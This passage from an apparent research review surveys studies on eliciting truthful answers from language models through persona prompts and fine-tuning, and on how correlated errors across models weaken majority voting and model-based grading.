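When the correct answer is in the training text but isn't the most common one, a prompt that describes a careful writer might get the model to give it. The table of GPT-3's results includes a direct test of this on a base model, in which a prompt that encouraged true answers raised their share from 20% to 58%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, because the prompt mostly replaced popular answers with uninformative ones.

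Some answers did change in substance. GPT-3 described aspartame as a sugar substitute not known to cause health problems when prompted for true answers, but listed cancer, diabetes and autism among its effects when prompted for false ones. When asked how long LSD stays in the spinal fluid, it gave myths under both prompts, and only the length of time differed.

Telling an assistant that it is an expert has small effects on its performance. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine instruction-tuned models on 27 tasks, including TruthfulQA, with prompts such as "You are an expert in math". The expert description helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and prompt. On average, each step towards a more specialized expert added 0.8 percentage points, and each step up in education added 0.7. The gains are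 probably small because instruction tuning has already taught these models to answer like someone trying to be right.

Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by as much as almost 30 points. That was the worst result from twelve names or six colours, so a typical name lowers accuracy less. Still, these models don't treat the description only as information about what the writer knows.

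Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that reliable writers may share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could then learn to recognize reliable writers, even on subjects where it hasn't seen their writing. They tested the idea by training small networks on equations from simulated writers, some reliable about every operation and others about none. The networks gave the right answer more probability when the equation came from a more reliable writer, even for operations that writer hadn't used in training. When each writer was reliable about different operations, the results varied widely.

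They also fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before the training and 74% after. Human judges rated 32% and 58% truthful. Training on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't improve the score, so the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions.

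The true answers in this training couldn't have taught Alpaca the facts it needed for the new questions, so it must have learned some of them earlier but given popular answers instead. The number is uncertain because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model can learn that pattern without learning the facts. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

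Koopman and Zuccon found something similar with prompts alone. They had each assistant write a passage explaining why a statement was a myth, then judge the statement with that passage in its context. Three of the four endorsed none of the myths, and GPT-4o endorsed 8%. But when the assistants wrote passages supporting the myths, Llama 3.3 endorsed 65% and Gemini 51%. The models had evidently learned the arguments on both sides. These results don't establish that they knew which side was right, since a model might refute a true statement just as convincingly.

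These experiments help people get better answers from a model only if they already know which answers are true, or at least which kinds of writers to trust. Someone who shares the misconception will probably word the question in a way that makes the popular answer more likely. In Koopman and Zuccon's test, adding "I truly believe" before myths generally made the assistants endorse more of them.

### When different models make the same mistake

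Taking the most common answer from several models can remove mistakes that only one of them makes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

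Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and such questions make up a growing share of a model's errors as it improves. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible cause, along with shared misconceptions and biases from pretraining. It found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and did so with confidence. All four models in the comparison failed the same 6 of 46 questions, but with so small a sample the result is only suggestive.

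The models' common mistakes also aren't necessarily human ones. In the neuroscience test described earlier, how hard a question was for models correlated only weakly with how hard it was for people.

A majority vote among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote among models this accurate would almost always have been right.

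The paper infers that the models collectively know the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Guessing could produce a similar figure. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The paper also concludes that no method of combining the answers without an answer key could recover that knowledge, but the failure of a majority vote doesn't prove this. A method that estimates each model's reliability, as Ghiasvand and colleagues did for human annotators, might do better.

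Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also counts questions that only one model got wrong, which is more relevant to a vote among models. If models rarely fail on the same questions, the correct ones can usually outvote the wrong one, even if models that fail together always choose the same wrong answer.

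Mistakes that models share also affect the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had the strongest model from each company mark the other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The graders scored models less accurate than themselves too high, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also marked down models more accurate than themselves, since a grader whose own answer is a misconception marks the correct answer wrong.
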